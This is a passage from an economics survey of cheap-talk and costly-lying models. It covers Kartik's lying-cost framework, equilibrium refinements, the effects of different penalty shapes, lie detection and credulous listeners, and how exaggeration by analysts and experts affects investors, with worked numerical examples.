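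When b is 0.05, cheap talk has equilibria with one, two and three intervals, and only the three-interval equilibrium passes the test. Chen and colleagues prove that only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes under a regularity condition, which the standard example satisfies. Without that condition, at least one equilibrium always passes, but several may.

In a babbling equilibrium, the speaker with the worst company sends the same message as everyone else, so the investor may think better of her company than even she would like. She may then want to prove that her company is bad, even though speakers usually exaggerate.

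Chen and colleagues consider equilibria with lying costs in which better types never make lower claims and higher claims never lead to lower actions. They show that as k shrinks to zero, any limit of such equilibria must pass the test. Suppose an equilibrium failed the test at a very small k. The worst type would then be in a group that the investor overrates by more than she wants. If that group claimed anything above 0, she could honestly claim 0 instead, avoiding the penalty and getting an action she liked at least as much.

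The group would therefore have to claim exactly 0. The next group up could then claim no more than the quality of its own lowest member, because otherwise that member could save money by choosing an unused claim in between. The same reasoning applies to each further group, so even the best companies would receive ratings below 1. But an analyst with a company of quality 1 could then tell the truth, pay nothing and do at least as well with the investor, so this equilibrium cannot exist.

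Chen and colleagues reach the same conclusion by instead assuming a small chance that the speaker is always honest and a small chance that the listener believes everything. They do not know whether equilibria that break the ordering of claims and actions could converge to something else. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, later obtained a single informative equilibrium without lying costs. They require strategies to respect a similar ordering, then repeatedly delete dominated strategies, which a player has no good reason to use. They also show that players who keep adjusting to each other's behaviour end up at the same outcome.

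The argument from vanishing lying costs depends on claims having a maximum, because without one even a tiny lying cost can support full revelation. A modeller who uses small lying costs to choose among cheap-talk equilibria has to decide first whether to assume a maximum.

### Other equilibria

Kartik does not claim that the cutoff equilibrium is the only one. Take b at 0.5 and k at 1 again, and suppose that every analyst claims 0.4 and that the investor would respond to any other claim by assuming the company was worthless and acting on 0. The investor learns nothing from a claim of 0.4, so he acts on 0.5. An analyst with a perfect company then loses 1.36 by claiming 0.4 and 2.25 by telling the truth. The analyst with the worst company loses 0.16 by claiming 0.4 and 0.25 by telling the truth. Nobody wants to deviate, so this is an equilibrium, although a strange one, because an investor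 who hears the highest possible praise concludes that the company is worthless.

Kartik excludes such cases with a criterion called monotonic D1, which Bernheim and Severinov (2003) devised for *Bequests as Signals*, a study of inheritance. It refines an older rule, D1, under which a listener attributes an unexpected claim to the type that would gain from making it under the widest range of responses. Monotonic D1 considers only responses in which a higher claim never leads to a lower action, and it requires that better types never make lower claims than worse ones.

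Under this criterion, the equilibrium in which everyone claims 0.4 fails. A claim of 0.41 must bring an action of at least 0.5. It appeals most to the analyst with the perfect company, for whom it is a smaller lie than 0.4, so the investor must attribute it to her and act on 1, and she therefore makes it. Any group that shares a claim below the top breaks up in the same way, because its best members can always switch to a slightly higher claim that no one is using. A group at the top can survive because no higher claim exists. Kartik proves that every equilibrium that meets the criterion is a cutoff equilibrium, except perhaps for the behaviour of the type exactly at the cutoff, and that at least one always exists.

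The added requirement accounts for much of what monotonic D1 excludes. In *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, Kartik (2005) studied a related game in which the sender can also throw away money to make a point, and found that ordinary D1 excluded little while the monotonic version was useful. Assuming that higher praise never lowers a listener's opinion is reasonable when ratings come from a familiar scale, but the assumption would fail for a listener who found a perfect score suspicious.

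Streb and Torrens (2015) object in *Meaningful Talk* that lying costs still leave too many equilibria. In their example, two people want to meet, and one tells the other whether she is on the left or the right. Each gets 1 if they meet and nothing otherwise, and the speaker pays a tiny fixed cost for naming the wrong side. This cost eliminates babbling. If the listener ignored her, she would tell the truth to avoid the cost, and he would then have reason to listen. But the cost does not eliminate a code in which "left" means right and "right" means left. A speaker who abandoned the code and told the truth would avoid the tiny cost but lose the 1 she gets from meeting.

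Their game has no conflict of interest, but similar codes exist in Kartik's model when the penalty is very small. With b at 0.1 and k at 0.005, there is an equilibrium in which analysts claim 1 for companies below about 0.30 and 0 for all better ones. Monotonic D1 excludes this equilibrium because better companies receive lower ratings in it. A large penalty rules out such codes without the criterion, because it keeps all claims near the truth. The objection therefore matters most when the penalty is small, because Kartik then has to assume that higher claims go with better types.

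Streb and Torrens would change the definition of equilibrium instead. In their version, a listener either trusts a message's literal meaning or disregards it, because he cannot work out a private code. This rules out the reversed codes, but it also rules out the investor who hears 0.525 and concludes 0.2, since he neither believes the claim nor ignores it.

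## How the shape of the penalty changes the lie

Streb and Torrens penalize every lie by the same small amount, whereas Kartik's penalty starts at zero and grows faster than the lie. To isolate the effect of the penalty, suppose the investor believes whatever the analyst says. If the analyst exaggerates by x, she loses (x − b)² plus the penalty for a lie of that size. With the squared penalty, kx², she does best to exaggerate by b/(1 + k), which is above zero however large k is.

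### Proportional and fixed penalties

Suppose instead that the penalty is c for each unit of exaggeration, or c|m − t|. A small exaggeration gains the analyst about 2b per unit and brings a penalty of c per unit. If c is at least 2b, even the smallest exaggeration leaves her worse off, so she tells the truth. If c is lower, she exaggerates by b − c/2. With b at 0.2, she adds 0.15 when c is 0.1 and 0.05 when c is 0.3, and she tells the truth once c reaches 0.4.

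The investor is then right to believe her, so honesty and trust form an equilibrium even if he is wary. No finite k produces this equilibrium with the squared penalty.

The proportional penalty still produces mild exaggeration when c is below 2b, but only because the analyst doesn't want the investor to overrate the company by more than b. A salesman on commission may want the buyer to think as highly of the product as possible. If each unit of the buyer's belief is worth g to him, he tells the truth when c is above g. When c is below g, he makes the highest claim he can, because if the first step of exaggeration benefits him, so does every later one. Under a squared penalty, each further step adds more to the penalty than the last, so he would exaggerate by g/(2k) if the scale allowed it.

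A fixed fine, F, for any lie also gives an all-or-nothing result, even for the analyst with a limited bias. She loses b² by telling the truth. The fine is the same for a lie of any size, so if she lies, she exaggerates by the full b and loses only F. She therefore tells the truth if F is above b² and exaggerates by b if it is below. With b at 0.2, the threshold is 0.04, so raising the fine from 0.01 to 0.03 doesn't change her report, but raising it from 0.03 to 0.05 makes her tell the truth.

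A fixed cost may describe conscience better than it describes fines. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (2024) models the ethical cost of lying as the same for every lie about a given state. A person might also have both a fixed dislike of lying and a cost that grows with the square of the lie. If the fixed part is 0.01 and k is 1, analysts with a bias below about 0.14 tell the truth and the rest exaggerate by at least 0.07. Even a slight fixed dislike of lying therefore removes the very small lies, which made honesty impossible under the squared penalty alone.

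### A margin for error

Regulators may have good reason to ignore small misstatements, because honest speakers also make mistakes and words can be imprecise. If language were precise in Bertomeu and Cheynel's model, a regulator could easily stop exaggeration by making the penalty for lying arbitrarily large.

Suppose an error of up to w carries no penalty, and a larger error carries a penalty of k times the square of the excess over w. An analyst whose bias b is no larger than w exaggerates by b and incurs no penalty. If b is larger than w, she exaggerates by (b + kw)/(1 + k), which is more than w. With b at 0.2, w at 0.05 and k at 1, she exaggerates by 0.125, compared with 0.1 if there were no penalty-free margin. Raising k reduces the exaggeration towards 0.05 but never below it.

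The next table compares the four penalties for analysts with different biases.

| Penalty | Exaggeration if b = 0.1 | If b = 0.2 | If b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, k = 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Proportional, c = 0.3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Fixed, F = 0.03 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Free margin of 0.05, then squared with k = 1 | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.225 |

Only the first and last penalties make every biased analyst exaggerate. Under the proportional and fixed penalties, some analysts stay honest and others lie, and the fixed penalty does not change the size of the lies that remain.

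### Penalties that depend on being found out

Many penalties apply only if someone discovers the lie. Suppose an analyst's payoff is 1 for honesty, 2 for an undetected lie, and −1 for a detected lie. If investigators detect a lie with probability p, the average payoff from lying is 2(1 − p) − p, or 2 − 3p. This is higher than the payoff from honesty when p is below one third.

The analyst may also be able to choose a smaller lie. Suppose an undetected lie of size x has a payoff of 1 + x, where x is at most 1, and a detected lie still has a payoff of −1. If investigators detect 30 per cent of lies regardless of size, the average payoff from lying is 0.4 + 0.7x. Small lies are then worse than honesty, but the largest lie has an average payoff of 1.1, so she tells that one. If investigators detect one third of lies, no lie has a higher average payoff than honesty.

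Now suppose larger lies are easier to spot, so that a lie of size x is detected with probability x/3. Investigators still detect the largest lie one third of the time, so it still gives her no more than honesty does. But a lie half that size goes undetected five times in six and gives her 1.08 on average, the most she can get. She therefore exaggerates moderately again, because investigators now miss most small lies. To make honesty her best choice, they would have to raise the chance of detection to at least x/2.

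Kartik calls the assumption that lying costs rise ever more steeply "a substantive but natural one", and justifies it with fines that rise in the same way. The assumption can also hold when fines are merely proportional to the lie, if larger lies are more likely to be detected. Suppose an auditor has a 50 per cent chance of finding a misstatement of 0.1 and fines it 0.02. For a misstatement of 0.05, both the chance and the fine are half as large. The expected penalties are 0.01 and 0.0025, the same as in the squared formula with k = 1.

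The assumption fits numbers on a continuous scale, such as profits, where a small overstatement can pass for an honest mistake. It fits other lies less well. An employer who dismisses anyone found to have lied on a job application imposes an almost fixed penalty, and a false claim to hold a degree is just as easy to check when the applicant nearly graduated.

### Clearing a pass mark

For everyone to exaggerate in Kartik's model, the receiver must also respond to small differences in the claim. Suppose the investor either buys the shares or doesn't, and buys only if the analyst claims a quality of at least 0.6. A sale is worth 0.04 to the analyst, and the penalty for lying is again k(m − t)², with k = 1.

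An analyst whose company is above 0.6 has no reason to lie. One whose company is just below it claims exactly 0.6, since a smaller exaggeration would gain her nothing and a larger one would increase her penalty. She lies only if the exaggeration needed is no larger than 0.2, the square root of 0.04. Companies between 0.4 and 0.6 therefore all receive a rating of 0.6, while analysts with worse companies tell the truth because reaching the pass mark would take too large a lie. Under a proportional penalty with c at 0.1, analysts with companies as low as 0.2 would also claim 0.6. Under a fixed fine of 0.03, every analyst whose company is below the pass mark would do so.

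Thresholds also matter in accounting. Bertomeu cites a model by Guttman and colleagues (2006) in which the cost of departing from a fixed reference point produces kinks at salient reporting thresholds.

A wary investor would demand a higher rating. Suppose all qualities are equally likely and he wants to buy only if the average quality is at least 0.6. He can refuse any claim below 0.7. Companies from 0.5 to 0.7 then all receive a rating of 0.7, and their average quality is 0.6, so he is just willing to buy. He buys the shares of half of all companies, including those between 0.5 and 0.6, which he would have rejected had he known their quality. *Biased Experts, Costly Lies, and Binary Decisions* (Hodler, Loertscher and Rohner, 2010) finds the same kind of mistake in a model where an expert prefers one decision whatever the facts and lying costs rise with the size of the lie. Some types of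 expert make claims that reveal their type, while others pool on the same claim, and the decision-maker sometimes takes the expert's preferred decision when an informed person would not.

At first, a weaker penalty makes the analyst more persuasive. If k falls to 0.25, the bar rises to 0.8 and the investor buys the shares of 60 per cent of companies. At a k of 0.0625, the bar reaches 1, the top of the scale, and he buys the shares of 80 per cent. If k falls further, he can't raise the bar. Too many analysts would claim 1 if he always bought after that claim, so in equilibrium he buys only some of the time. With k at 0.02, he buys the shares of about 26 per cent of companies, and as k approaches zero his purchases fall towards zero, because the average company isn't good enough.

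*Persuasion, binary choice, and the costs of dishonesty* (2014) proves that the probability that an expert gets his way first rises and then falls as dishonest messages become more costly. An expert who gains from persuasion might therefore prefer some penalty on his own lies to none.

The rising part of this curve, where lying costs are low, depends on claims having a maximum. If analysts could claim more than 1 in the example, the investor could keep raising the claim he required before buying, and he would buy in 80 per cent of cases however small k became, provided it stayed above zero. *Influential News and Policy-making* (2021) models a media outlet that favours one of two candidates and reports to a voter. The outlet always reveals the truth when misreporting costs are extremely high and fully persuades the voter as they approach zero.

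### Saying less instead of lying

All these penalties apply to false statements, so an analyst might avoid them by saying nothing or by making a claim too vague to be false. Kartik examines both possibilities, assuming that the sender always wants to seem as good as possible.

Letting analysts stay silent without penalty does not restore full revelation. If silence revealed a quality above zero, every analyst of lower quality would stay silent too. Full revelation would therefore still require a separate numerical claim for every type above zero, and the claims would run out as before. The equilibria with a cutoff survive if the investor takes silence as a sign of the lowest quality, because an honest number also carries no penalty and never leaves the analyst worse off than silence.

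Now suppose the analyst may name a range. Kartik suggests that one natural rule is to judge a vague statement by its most favourable interpretation, so the size of the lie is the distance from the truth to the nearest value in the range. If the true quality is 0.5, "between 0.6 and 0.9" carries the same penalty as a claim of exactly 0.6, and "between 0.5 and 0.9" carries no penalty.

An investor who takes the middle of the range would act on 0.7 after that second claim, which is what the analyst wants with a bias of 0.2. She can do the same for any quality up to 0.6 by naming a range that starts at the truth and is 0.4 wide. Even an infinite k would not affect her, because she never says anything false.

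Kartik's investor instead assumes the lowest value in the range. The analyst then gains nothing by being vague. If the truth lies above the lowest value, she can state the truth for no greater penalty and get an action at least as high. If the truth is at or below the lowest value, she can claim that value exactly, for the same penalty and the same action. So if higher claims never bring lower actions in an equilibrium with exact claims, it remains an equilibrium when vague claims are allowed.

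This scepticism can develop step by step, like the unravelling in Milgrom's model. Suppose the investor believes exact claims but sets his action at 0.5, the average quality, when an analyst stays silent. With b at 0.2 and k at 1, analysts whose companies have quality between about 0.16 and 0.44 prefer silence to their best exaggerated claim. The average quality of these companies is 0.3. If he lowers his action to 0.3, only analysts whose companies are below about 0.24 stay silent, and the average falls to 0.12. If he then lowers it to 0.12, only those with companies below 0.06 stay silent. Once he lowers his action again to account for that, nobody stays silent.

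The process would stop early if some analysts were silent because they knew nothing, since the investor could not then treat silence as proof of a bad company. In another equilibrium, everyone stays silent and the investor ignores any claim. Kartik notes that D1, the rule for interpreting unexpected claims, excludes this equilibrium for any k above zero.

A regulator could keep vague claims from escaping the penalty, without relying on the investor, by penalizing misleading impressions as well as false statements. *Vague lies and lax standards of proof* (Drugov and Troya-Martinez, 2018) studies a seller who chooses how biased and how imprecise to make his advice, and an authority that may fine him for misleading buyers.

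### When the listener can spot lies

An analyst may also lose from lying because the investor notices the lie and adjusts his opinion. Economists have modelled this case without any fine or dislike of lying, and the resulting lies look quite different from inflated language.

In a model by Dziuda and Salas (2018), the sender wants the receiver's action to be as high as possible, and the receiver detects each lie with a fixed probability. The main result, as summarised in *Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022), is that the worst types lie and claim to be among the best, while middling and high types tell the truth.

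Suppose qualities from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the analyst's payoff equals the investor's action, and the investor detects half of all lies. In equilibrium, analysts with companies below 0.4 claim some value above 0.6, and everyone else is honest. When the investor detects a lie, he acts on 0.2, the average quality of the liars' companies. When he sees a claim above 0.6 that he hasn't detected as a lie, he acts on 0.6, because some of these claims are undetected lies. A lie therefore gives the analyst 0.4 on average, so an analyst with a company at 0.5 does better by telling the truth, which the investor believes. If the investor detects 80 per cent of lies, only analysts with companies below 0.25 lie.

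Under Kartik's penalty, by contrast, middling analysts exaggerate and the investor can subtract the exaggeration. Sadakane and Tam distinguish this inflated language from the lies in their own model, which work as disguises because the receiver cannot tell a liar from the honest type she imitates.

Detection can also remove lying entirely when the two sides' interests partly agree. *Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) proves that the receiver can learn the exact truth in equilibrium even if he detects fewer than half of all lies. But better detection does not always help, because if every message must state an exact value, full revelation is possible only when detection is certain or its probability is in an intermediate range.

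The squared losses used earlier, without a lying cost, suggest why. Let b be 0.1, and suppose that everyone is honest and the investor believes them. An analyst with a worthless company would like to claim 0.1. If the investor acted on 0 when he detected her lie, she would not be deterred, because he would also act on 0 if she were honest. He can deter her by acting on 1, which is far more than she wants. But an analyst with a company at 0.9 wants him to act on exactly 1. If he detects 99 per cent of lies, she gains by falsely claiming 0.1 and expecting to be caught. Her expected loss is 0.0081, compared with 0.01 for honesty. If he detects only half, the lie is no longer worthwhile, because the risk that he will believe her is too great.

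In this example, honesty and trust can form an equilibrium if the investor detects between about 4 and 98 per cent of lies, or all of them. The equilibrium requires the investor to hold the strange belief that someone who falsely claims 0.1 must have an excellent company. Balbuzanov also finds that allowing vague messages makes full revelation possible whenever the probability of detection is high enough.

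In Sadakane and Tam's model, the receiver decides whether to pay for an inspection. He would not pay to inspect claims he knew were honest, so the threat of inspection is credible only if some senders lie. In his best equilibrium when all qualities are equally likely, the top types make exact, truthful claims, the bottom types copy them, and he inspects these claims at random. The middle types make a vague but truthful claim that he never inspects. Inspections cost him exactly as much as their information is worth, so he benefits only by deterring the middle types from lying.

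They also find that he does better with an inspection that reveals only whether the claim is false than with an equally expensive one that reveals the true quality. If inspection revealed the quality, a liar would get the same action as if she had told the truth, so she would have nothing to lose by lying.

Detection can fail to help at all when the sender can commit in advance to a rule for what she will report. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) shows that she may respond to better detection by lying more. Suppose one third of companies are good, and the investor buys if a company is at least 50 per cent likely to be good. Without detection, the analyst says "buy" for every good company and half of the bad ones, which leaves the investor just willing to follow her advice.

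If he detects a quarter of lies, she says "buy" for two thirds of the bad companies. He rejects the quarter of these that he detects, so he still buys half of all the bad ones. Neither side's payoff changes until he detects more than half of lies. Beyond that point, better detection helps him and harms her, because she already recommends every bad company and can't add more lies of this kind.

This sender loses only the sale if her lie is detected, and Min and Ederer acknowledge that a dislike of lying would work against the effect. The effect also depends on her ability to commit. When commitment and detection are both weak, a small improvement in detection helps the investor, but a larger one can leave him worse off because it makes more lying worthwhile for her.

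## Listeners who discount, listeners who believe, and who is misled

Under the squared penalty, an analyst tells a larger lie to an investor who doubts her than to one who believes her. Suppose again that she forecasts a company's profit in millions of dollars, on a scale with no upper limit, with bias b = 0.5 and cost intensity k = 1.

### How doubt enlarges the lie

If the investor is credulous, the analyst exaggerates by b/(1 + k), as before. That is 0.25 here, and the investor overestimates the profit by the same amount.

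Now suppose he subtracts a fixed discount, d, from every forecast. If she exaggerates by x, his action is x − d above the truth, so she loses (x − d − b)² + kx². This is the credulous case with b + d in place of b, and her best exaggeration is (b + d)/(1 + k). He then overestimates the profit by:

(b + d)/(1 + k) − d = (b − kd)/(1 + k)

If he subtracts 0.25, she exaggerates by 0.375, and his error falls only to 0.125 because she has added back half of his discount. In general, she adds back a fraction 1/(1 + k) of the discount, which is nearly all of it when the penalty is weak. If he subtracts too much, such as 1, she exaggerates by only 0.75, so he acts on a figure 0.25 below the truth.

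An investor who compares past forecasts with actual profits would notice that a discount of 0.25 was too small. Suppose that he starts by trusting her completely, then in each later round subtracts whatever she added in the round before, and that she responds with her best exaggeration for each round.

| Round | Exaggeration, k = 1 | Investor's error, k = 1 | Exaggeration, k = 0.1 | Investor's error, k = 0.1 |
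|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.4375 | 0.0625 | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.4995 | 0.0005 | 3.07 | 0.19 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 0 | 4.54 | 0.05 |

The exaggeration climbs towards b/k, the equilibrium amount derived earlier, which is 0.5 in one case and 5 in the other. The investor's error is divided by 1 + k each round. His scepticism therefore gradually removes the deception, but it also makes the lies bigger. When the penalty is weak, the error shrinks slowly, so he hears ever larger lies for many rounds and is still slightly misled by them.

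The calculation assumes that the analyst considers only the current round. If she expected exaggerating now to raise listeners' discount later, she would have some reason to exaggerate less.

### When believers take the place of a penalty

Suppose now that lying carries no penalty, but a share q of investors take every forecast literally. The others know how the analyst behaves and work out the true profit. She gives all investors the same forecast and wants their average response to be b above the true profit.

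Suppose a manager wants investors' average estimate of profit to be b above the truth. A fraction q of investors believe her report, and the rest correctly discount any exaggeration. If she exaggerates by x, the average estimate is qx above the truth, so she gets the average she wants when x = b/q. For example, if b is 0.1 and a quarter of investors are believers, she exaggerates by 0.4. The believers then overestimate the profit by 0.4 and the others estimate it correctly, which makes the average 0.1 too high.

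Kartik and colleagues prove that this is the only equilibrium in which claims rise smoothly with the truth and reveal it to wary investors. The analyst achieves her ideal outcome at every level of profit and for any share of believers above zero. Under a lying cost, she would always like the investor to think slightly better of the company, and only the penalty stops her from exaggerating more. Here she has no reason to raise her forecast, because doing so would push the average response past the level she wants.

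She would make the same forecast even if the wary investors already knew the truth. Her language is therefore not inflated under the definition in Kartik's later article, which compares a claim with the one the speaker would make if listeners knew the truth. It is inflated under the 2007 article's definition because the literal claim exceeds the truth.

The theorem also covers people who suspect exaggeration but cannot work out how much. Suppose the believers in the example all subtract 0.2. The analyst raises her forecast by another 0.2, to 0.6 above the truth, and they still overestimate the profit by 0.4. A warning that leads every believer to apply the same modest discount would therefore not reduce their error.

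When there are fewer believers, each one loses more. If their share falls from 25 to 5 per cent, the exaggeration rises from 0.4 to 2, and each believer's loss rises from 0.16 to 4. The average loss across the whole market also rises, from 0.04 to 0.2.

An analyst with a single client cannot rely on averages. If she thinks the client is credulous with probability 0.25, she again adds b/q, or 0.4, in the equilibrium that Kartik and colleagues calculate for this case. His action is then 0.1 lower than she wants if he is wary and 0.3 higher if he believes her. Her expected loss is 0.03, and it grows without limit as the probability that he is credulous approaches zero.

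Her fear of being believed now acts as a lying cost. Kartik shows that it fits his model with k equal to q/(1 − q), which is one third here. The claim that minimizes this cost is the one she would want a believer to act on, 0.1 above the truth, and she adds b/k, or 0.3, to that. She exaggerates this way as long as she thinks the client might be credulous, even if he isn't.

Believers and a penalty can also operate together. If the analyst cares about the market's average response and bears the squared lying cost as well, the same kind of calculation gives an exaggeration of b/(q + k). This equals b/k when nobody is credulous and b/(1 + k) when everybody is. With b back at 0.5 and a weak penalty, k = 0.1, the results are:

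| Share of believers | Exaggeration | Loss of each believer | Average loss of all investors | Analyst's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 2.50 | 6.25 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 1% | 4.55 | 20.7 | 0.21 | 2.27 |
| 0% | 5.00 | – | 0 | 2.75 |

Believers restrain the analyst, because a large lie would move them further than she wants. Teaching some of them to discount her claims therefore lets her exaggerate more to the rest. The average loss is highest when the share of believers equals k, so a campaign that cut that share from half to a tenth would nearly double the loss. Only a campaign that reached almost everyone would reduce the loss.

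### Believers and honest analysts on a scale with a maximum

Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, study a model in which claims have a maximum and lying carries no penalty. The analyst faces one investor, who may be credulous. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 with all values equally likely, b is 0.1, and the investor is credulous with probability q = 0.5. The analyst then overstates the quality of every company below 0.76 by b/q, or 0.2. Better companies all receive a claim of 1, which a wary investor treats as a quality of 0.88, the average for that group.

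If the chance that an investor is credulous falls to a quarter, she adds 0.4, and claims reach the top of the scale at a quality of 0.6. A believer's average loss rises from 0.035 to 0.117. A wary investor's loss also rises, from 0.001 to 0.005, because more companies now share the top claim. When the chance is below a quarter, the companies at the top split into several groups with slightly different claims, all close to 1.

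In this model, educating investors therefore hurts both wary investors and believers, although a believer who becomes wary still gains from the change. Widening the scale while the bias stays fixed helps wary investors and hurts believers, because a smaller share of companies then clusters at the top of the scale.

Ottaviani and Squintani also compare a world where everyone is credulous with one where nobody is. If b is 0.1 and the analyst knows which type of investor she faces, a credulous investor loses about 0.009 on average, while a wary one loses 0.031 even in the most informative cheap-talk equilibrium. An investor who trusts the analyst in effect lets her decide, and Dessein's comparison already showed that delegation is better for the investor than cheap talk at this bias. *Strategic communication of narratives* (2024), which models a sender who offers self-serving interpretations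 of past data, likewise finds that the receiver sometimes prefers to be naive.

Credulous listeners have this advantage because so much stays hidden from a wary listener when lying carries no penalty. When lying is penalized and the scale is open-ended, a wary listener learns the exact truth, so he could gain nothing by being naive.

The equilibrium with a fixed exaggeration is weak at the bottom of the scale because it depends on how the investor interprets claims that no analyst makes. When the chance of credulity is one half, no analyst claims less than 0.2, and the investor has to treat a claim below 0.2 as a sign of an excellent company. If he took it as a sign of a worthless one, the analyst with the worst company would do better by claiming 0.1.

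Believers don't guarantee inflated language either. If they are rare enough, analysts could claim 0.15 for every company below 0.3 and 0.65 for all the others. Wary investors would act on those values anyway, so both kinds of investor respond alike. But this is one of the equilibria mentioned earlier that rest on implausible beliefs, since it requires wary investors to think better of a company after a claim just below 0.15.

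Chen (2011), in *Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers*, adds analysts who always tell the truth. Any claim could come from an honest analyst, so the investor always has a basis for interpreting it, and the theorist no longer has to make up the investor's beliefs. The other analysts exaggerate, wary investors discount what they hear, and many analysts cluster on the same claims.

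Chen finds that a wary investor may respond to a bolder claim with a more moderate action. In a simplified example, four analysts in five always report a company's true quality, and the fifth always adds 0.2, up to a maximum claim of 1. A claim of 0.99 probably comes from an honest analyst, so the investor's best estimate is 0.95. A claim of exactly 1 almost certainly comes from an exaggerator, whose company's true quality could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1, so the investor's estimate falls to 0.9.

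As honest analysts and credulous investors both become very rare, Chen's model selects the same cheap-talk equilibrium as the test Chen and colleagues proposed, and strategic analysts make only the highest claims.

### Investors with evidence of their own

An investor may also have information from other sources, such as his own research or a later earnings report. *Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) studies how this changes the analyst's exaggeration. In the model, a company is either good or bad, and the analyst's type is the probability she assigns to the company being good. She bears a lying cost and wants the investor's final estimate of that probability to be as high as possible. After hearing her claim, he sees independent evidence and updates his estimate.

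Their main theorem concerns two people who start with different estimates. Under standard conditions, each expects new evidence to move the other's estimate towards her own, and better evidence to move it further.

Suppose the analyst thinks a company has a 40 per cent chance of being good, and a false claim has persuaded the investor that the chance is 50 per cent. The investor then sees evidence that points the right way 80 per cent of the time. Favourable evidence would raise his estimate to 80 per cent, and unfavourable evidence would lower it to 20 per cent. The analyst thinks the evidence has a 44 per cent chance of being favourable, so she expects his estimate to be 46.4 per cent on average. The lie gained her 10 percentage points before the evidence, but she expects to keep only 6.4 after it. If the evidence is right 90 per cent of the time, she expects to keep only 3.6.

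Better evidence therefore reduces the gain from passing for a slightly better type. Smaller lies are enough to separate the types, so every type exaggerates less and bears a lower lying cost. The evidence helps the analyst by making a deviation less tempting, and it also gives the investor information about the company that she doesn't have. It doesn't correct any false belief about her information, because he could already work out everything she knew.

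If claims have a maximum, better evidence also raises the cutoff below which analysts reveal their type. Analysts with independent information can have the same effect on one another, even if some want the investor to think well of the company and others want him to think badly of it. When one analyst reveals more, the others gain less from lying, so they reveal more too. A heavier penalty on one analyst can therefore make all of them more informative.

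The result depends on how the analyst's payoff varies with the investor's estimate. Suppose her payoff, before the lying cost, is the odds that the company is good (the probability that it is good divided by the probability that it is bad) rather than the probability. Evidence that is right 80 per cent of the time multiplies the odds by 4 if it is favourable and by one quarter if it is not. An analyst who thinks favourable and unfavourable evidence equally likely expects it to multiply the odds by 2.125 on average. Any increase in the odds she gains by lying is then worth more than twice what it would be without the evidence, so she exaggerates more.

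Some kinds of evidence also make lying more attractive. For example, a company may be bad, average or excellent, and a test may reveal only whether it is average. An investor who learns that it isn't must rely on the analyst to tell him whether it is bad or excellent, so the analyst gains more from lying.

### Who bears the loss

When every investor subtracts the right amount, only the analyst loses from her exaggeration. Losses may not be comparable between people, but with b at 0.5 and k at 0.1, full discounting reduces a credulous investor's loss by only 0.21 while raising the analyst's from 0.02 to 2.75.

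Sobel calls a message damaging if the sender could have sent another that would have left the receiver better off. As with deception, an inflated claim damages a credulous investor if it changes his decision, but not an investor who decodes it exactly.

The distinction affects how regulators might judge a claim. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's guidelines, as Sobel describes them, a practice is deceptive if it misleads a consumer who acts reasonably and materially affects that consumer. Sobel points out that "reasonable" could describe either a credulous person or a fully rational one. An inflated rating could therefore be deceptive under the first reading and harmless under the second.

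Credulous investors are also a reason to regulate conflicts of interest. Kartik and colleagues discuss "Chinese walls", rules that separate a bank's research department from its investment-banking business. In ordinary cheap talk, the conflict of interest makes the bank's advice less informative but doesn't mislead investors on average. This also hurts the bank, so it would want to separate the two businesses even without a law. If some of its clients are credulous, the bank can profit from deceiving them and may refuse to separate the businesses. Mandatory separation would protect those clients and leave wary investors unaffected, since they can decode the claims in either case.

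Ottaviani and Squintani likewise favour reducing the expert's bias over warning the audience, for instance by creating bodies of experts with no ties to interest groups. In their model, the expert reveals more information when the bias is reduced, but less when the audience is educated.

A regulator could also raise the penalty. Suppose a tenth of investors are credulous and b is 0.5. Raising k from 0.1 to 1 cuts each believer's loss from 6.25 to 0.21. It also lowers the analyst's loss from 0.69 to 0.41, because she no longer has to tell such large lies to a mostly wary market. But if more than about 18 per cent of investors are credulous, she does better under the weaker penalty, so analysts with the most trusting clients have the strongest reason to oppose the change.

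## When exaggeration hides information

On a scale with no maximum, a wary investor who knows how much the analyst exaggerates can subtract the right amount and learn what the analyst knows. This can fail in two ways. The official language may measure the truth imperfectly, so removing the exaggeration still leaves the investor with a flawed measure. Or analysts may differ in how much they gain from praise, so the investor doesn't know how much to subtract.

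### When the literally correct rating is inaccurate

Suppose a bank's rulebook prescribes a rating for every company, based partly on the company's accounts. An analyst who has done her own research knows that the prescribed rating is too generous for some companies and too harsh for others. Bertomeu and Cheynel model this situation. A company's true quality, θ, follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero. The analyst observes s, a slightly inaccurate signal of θ. The literally correct rating is s + x, where x is "language noise" that she can see but the investor can't. Bertomeu and Cheynel compare s to a job applicant's real ability and s + x to the grades and job titles on a CV.

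If she gives the rating r, her payoff is:

P − (c/2)(r − s − x)² − (e/2)(P − Q)²

Here P is the investor's estimate of quality after he hears the rating, and Q is her own estimate. The first term is her gain from a higher P. The second is the lying cost, which has intensity c and depends on how far she departs from the rulebook. The third is a deception cost, which depends on how far P is from Q. It might represent damages she owes to misled clients, or a stake in their success.

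When e is above zero, she wants his estimate to be 1/e above her own. Her payoff is then the same as in Kartik's model with b = 1/e and k = c/e, apart from a constant and a change of scale, and only the language noise is new.

Bertomeu and Cheynel look for an equilibrium in which the investor's estimate rises by a fixed amount, β, for each extra unit of rating. This sensitivity is the positive solution of:

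−eβ² + β(eλ − cΔ) + c = 0

λ is the share of the variation in s that reflects true quality, and Δ is the variance of the literally correct rating divided by the variance of true quality. If the language noise averages zero, the average exaggeration is β/c, where the marginal cost of lying equals the gain from a higher rating.

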